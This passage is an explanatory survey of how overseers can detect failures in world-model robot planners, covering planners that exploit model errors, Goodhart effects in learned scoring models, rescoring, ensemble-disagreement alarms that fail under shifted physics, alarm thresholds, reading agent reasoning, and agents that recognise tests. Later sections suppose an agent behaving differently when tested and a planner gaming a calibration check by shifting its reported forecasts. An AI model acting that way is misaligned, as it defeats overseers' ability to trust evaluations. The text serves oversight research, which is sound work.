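*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such evidence from robot planners that look for the actions whose predicted final image is closest to a picture of the goal. On 112 tasks with a simulated robot arm, the plan with the smallest predicted distance to the goal image failed 68 times. In all 68 failures the prediction was too optimistic, with the real distance typically 2.3 times the predicted one.

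For each task they also had the model score a plan known to work. Its real cost was zero, but the model predicted 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the plans that the planner chose. The model was too pessimistic about a good plan and too optimistic about the failed plans it scored better, which suggests that the planner was exploiting the model's errors rather than that the model was optimistic in general. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this difference, because the cost is a distance and cannot be negative, so any error in predicting a perfect plan makes it look worse. Looking only at failures also favours plans that turned out worse than predicted.

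Overseers can also use the known plan to check whether the search found a good option. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, Jia and colleagues examined 20 failures and recorded 900 candidate plans for each. In 17 of them, the model scored the known plan better than every recorded candidate, so the planner would have chosen it, but the search had not found a plan that good. With the robot arm, the search always found at least one candidate that the model rated as highly as the known plan.

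These diagnoses call for different remedies. With one world model, a search four times larger raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96 on the block task but lowered them from 45 to 43 out of 112 with the robot arm. With a second world model, the larger search raised successes on both, from 68 to 70 on the block task and from 27 to 34 with the robot arm.

A planner can also choose badly when its predictions are right. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that the reward or cost a planner uses to compare plans may omit a hazard. Jia and colleagues tested whether the robot arm's cost was flawed by computing it from real final images instead of predicted ones. The cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when computed from real images, but only 0.54 when computed from predicted ones. The cost was therefore a good measure of success, and the errors were in the predictions.

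### Why average accuracy is a poor warning

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, fixed a set of 128 candidate plans for each starting situation and ran them all in a simulator. Between 35 and 83 percent of the variance in the models' errors came from shifts that changed every candidate's score by the same amount, which cannot change the planner's choice. Further training reduced the prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but reliably improved the choice of plan in only seven. An overseer should therefore check whether the model ranks pairs of plans correctly, as well as how large its errors are.

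Those pairs should come from the planner's own candidates. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied planners that used accurate physics but learned from people's comparisons which behaviour was better. One scoring model, trained on 300 comparisons of a robot arm opening a drawer, agreed with 97 percent of the human judgements held back for testing. A planner that searched hard for high scores from this model never opened the drawer in 20 runs, usually pulling in front of the handle without touching it. A policy that imitated demonstrations opened it in all 10 runs.

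The person could not choose between the two options in 55 of the 300 pairs. The test accuracy excluded these pairs, although a planner choosing among similar plans depends on such close comparisons. Another scoring model for the drawer was 88 percent accurate on held-out comparisons, but its scores for the planner's own candidates correlated at only 0.07 with their true value.

Bakshi and Bose then used rankings of 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates to decide how hard it should search. When the person who had trained the scoring model ranked the pairs, the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher ranked them, the planner hardly searched and the drawer opened in every run. The sample is small, but the results fit the expectation that a judge will overlook errors it shares with the model it is judging.

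### Rescoring with a second model

If nobody can run the rejected plans, the overseer can have a separately trained model score the chosen plan. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, with random errors in its scores that have a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, it will overrate the plan it chooses by about 25 points. A second model with unrelated errors would score that plan correctly on average, so the score would drop by about 25 points. But if the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second model would overrate the plan by about 20 points, and the score would drop by only about 5.

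A large drop in score after rescoring is good evidence of selection, but a small drop may only mean that the models make the same mistakes. Rescoring also misses any general optimism that the models share.

Lu and colleagues used several models to choose plans, which should help to the extent that the models' errors differ. Combining the scores of three separately trained versions of a model, with a penalty for disagreement, raised success on the block task from 89.6 to 92.0 percent. A single version given three times as many candidate plans succeeded 89.3 percent of the time. The three versions had the same starting point and similar training data, which may explain why the gain was modest.

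Where no copy of the environment exists, an overseer could instead have the agent occasionally carry out one of its runner-up plans, chosen at random. This would show how rejected plans actually turn out, but it is acceptable only where a worse plan would do little harm.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Overseers can also watch for disagreement between models before the agent acts. Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this in *Nothing to Disagree About* with three world models of the block task, trained from different random starting points on overlapping data. They set an alarm to go off in 5 percent of ordinary rollouts, then changed the simulated world.

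| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Disagreement | Rollouts that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.8 times as large | Fell by 23% | 2% |
| Sudden shove to the block | 11.2 times as large | Fell by 26% two steps later | 3% |

The alarm therefore went off less often after these changes than when nothing had changed. The largest rise in disagreement, 13 percent, came from new lighting that had no effect on the physics.

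Disagreement among the models was a more useful signal in familiar conditions. When the models predicted one step ahead, it identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. In imagined rollouts, which a planner relies on, the AUROC fell from 0.77 at the first step to 0.62 by the fifteenth.

Disagreement between models measures only the part of their error that varies from one to another. If three models predict that a block will slide 9, 10 and 11 centimetres and it slides 30, they are all wrong by about 20 centimetres but differ by at most 2. Models trained on the same data can share such an error because training on that data does not correct it in any of them.

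Khan and Šiljak traced the shared error by changing the models' input images. Each model received three recent images, which showed how the block had been moving. Replacing the older images with copies of the newest removed this information but changed the prediction error by at most a few percent, even on the slippery floor. The training data contained only one level of friction, so the models could fit it without using the block's motion. Since none of them used the motion, it could not make their predictions differ. These three models had much less training than the published version, but that version did not use the motion either.

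Other experiments also found that disagreement between models predicts error best near the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 for behaviour like that of a trained policy and 0.03 for random behaviour. *Biased Dreams* (2026) reports that, in another type of world model, long rollouts drift towards familiar situations, so the models can agree more as their predictions get worse. Khan and Šiljak's models instead disagreed more as rollouts grew longer, but the disagreement became less informative.

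Checking one language model against another has the same weakness, because even models from different companies tend to make the same forecasting errors. By contrast, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, though those figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

### Comparing predictions with what happens next

A monitor can also compare each prediction with the observation that follows. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, the difference between the two doubled on the slippery floor and rose fivefold after the shove, so it responded to both changes that disagreement missed. But the monitor can measure this difference only after the agent has acted, which is too late to prevent an irreversible mistake.

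Any such alarm needs a threshold. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets it at the highest score seen in 19 successful runs. If the next successful run is like the others, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest score of all 20, so the false-alarm rate is 5 percent per run. Using the highest score from each run accounts for the way false alarms accumulate over many steps. If the steps were independent, an alarm with a 1 percent chance of going off by mistake at each step would interrupt about 87 percent of successful 200-step runs.

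Catching more failures usually means accepting more false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a signal based on what the robot observes with one based on its planned actions. Requiring both signals caught 91 percent of failures, while a variant that caught every failure gave false alarms very often. In the real-robot tests of *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), one of the methods compared flagged about 60 percent of successful runs. *MEND* (2026), which looks for errors in imagined rollouts without labelled examples, reached an AUROC of up to 0.80.

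Whether such rates are good enough depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose an alarm catches 91 percent of failures but also goes off in 10 percent of successful runs. If half of all runs fail, about 9 in 10 alarms are genuine. If 1 percent fail, only about 1 in 12 alarms is genuine, and the people responding may start to ignore them.

### Reading which branches the agent considered

When an agent writes out its reasoning, an overseer can list the possible outcomes the agent mentions and compare them with the hazards planted in the task. For instance, before repeating a payment that seemed to fail, the agent should mention that the first one may have gone through. If it never does so across many runs, that suggests it systematically overlooks this possibility.

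Written reasoning is weak evidence of which branches affected a decision, because an agent may take account of a branch without writing it down, or write it down and then ignore it, as the students did with their worst-case scenarios. An overseer can check whether a written branch matters by replaying the decision with that sentence added or removed, as Anthropic did with statements about whether the systems were real. Overseers also can't count on stated reasoning remaining informative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

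### When a good test result does not carry over

Even a large, well-designed test applies to real use only if the agent behaves similarly there. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that their calculation assumes the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in a real run, whatever happened earlier in that run, than when testers started it at that stage. Their test does not check this assumption. For planted hazards, the equivalent assumption is that the agent is no more likely to miss a hazard after hours of work, when it may already hold a mistaken belief, than at the start of a short test.

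An agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that if it then follows the same strategy in every test, adding other kinds of test will not help much, because they will all measure that strategy. Overseers can make tests harder to recognise by planting hazards in what looks like ordinary work, but only where the agent's mistakes cannot hurt anyone.

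Training an agent on a test for bias can improve its results on the test without removing the bias. In the household tasks, Hathidara's confidence training lowered the agent's average confidence across all steps from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, depending on the version of the method. Much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning that success was rare. It did not clearly get better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

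A planner could similarly learn to subtract 40 points from every forecast it reports. Its optimism gap might disappear, but it would still choose the same plans. Comparing chosen and unchosen plans would still reveal the problem if the overseer used the scores the planner ranks plans by, rather than the forecasts it reports.

Adding the test's hazards to the training data has a similar effect. Khan and Šiljak expect that training on several levels of friction would very likely make their models respond to a slippery floor, but not to other conditions that had stayed constant in the data. An overseer therefore needs to keep whole kinds of hazard out of training, not just particular examples, and to switch to new kinds once developers have used the test results to improve the agent.
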